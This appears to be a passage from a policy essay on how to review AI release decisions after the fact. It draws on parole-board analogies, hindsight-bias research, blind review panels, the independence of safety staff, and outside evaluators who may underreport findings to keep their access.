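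This kind of review requires boards to record numerical forecasts, which they seldom do, and it cannot test forecasts about people who were not released. AI developers have a worse problem. If a company released ten models and estimated that each had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, there would probably be no catastrophe whether the true chance was 1 percent or 5 percent.

Developers and testers can still forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as how soon outsiders will defeat a filter or how well the next model will do on a test. Britain's AI Security Institute made such a forecast about its Zero Energy test, and GPT-6.2 Astra's performance proved it wrong. One wrong forecast proves little, but a public record of them would show whose judgement deserves more weight when the stakes are higher.

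### Hindsight and dependence

Reviewers who know how a case ended tend to think the ending was foreseeable. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those who judged before any flood thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Others read much the same evidence but learned that a flood had happened, and most of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. An instruction designed to counter the effect made no significant difference.

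AI companies could face such judgements in court. InfoCom notes that, under Amodei's proposal, a company that complied with the new safety rules could still be liable for harm. Amodei would base liability on a lack of reasonable care, and a jury would have to decide what was reasonable after seeing the damage. The bias can also help careless decision makers, because people rarely review a reckless release that ends well.

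The best protection against hindsight bias is to hide the outcome from the reviewer. An inspector could give a panel 20 old files, ten from releases that ended badly and ten from releases that did not, without revealing which is which. If the panel criticises six decisions in each group, the bad outcomes were not due to the faults it found. If it criticises nine in the first group and two in the second, the faults probably mattered.

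The Court of Appeal used a legal rule to similar effect when it largely ignored what the men had done since they were sentenced. Tolbert was convicted of another robbery in 2014, which the appeal judges disregarded. The robbery might show that he had always been dangerous, or that a sentence with no fixed end had demoralised him. The judges conceded that knowledge about how young people's brains mature had grown since the original hearings, so they took care to show that the older guidance already made the same point about youth.

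A safety case helps the reviewer because it records what a developer believed before the release. The reviewer also needs the rules that applied at the time of release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its whole safety rulebook. If the company kept only the new version, nobody could later tell whether it had broken the old one.

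Reviewers may also depend on the people they review. After the Worboys ruling, the Justice Secretary pressed the chair of the Parole Board to resign. Later in 2018 the High Court held that Board members were not independent enough, because they served short terms and the minister could remove them too easily. The court could rule this way because the law requires the Board to be independent, but no such requirement protects the staff who write dissent reports at an AI company.

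In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied firing them for raising concerns. The three warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but even if OpenAI is, a colleague who has to write the next dissent report may be more careful about what he includes.

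Outside evaluators have more freedom, but the developer chooses them and may not invite them back. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of a serious fault, and evaluators find such a fault 80 percent of the time. If they report everything they find, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault to about 5 percent. If they keep quiet about half of what they find, to protect their access, a clean report lowers it only to 13 percent. If such a fault made the model dangerous, that would be above the earlier cut-off of 9 percent, and a reader who trusted the report would release a model that should stay in custody. A public body could remove most of this pressure by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a levy on all developers and guaranteeing their access for a fixed term.
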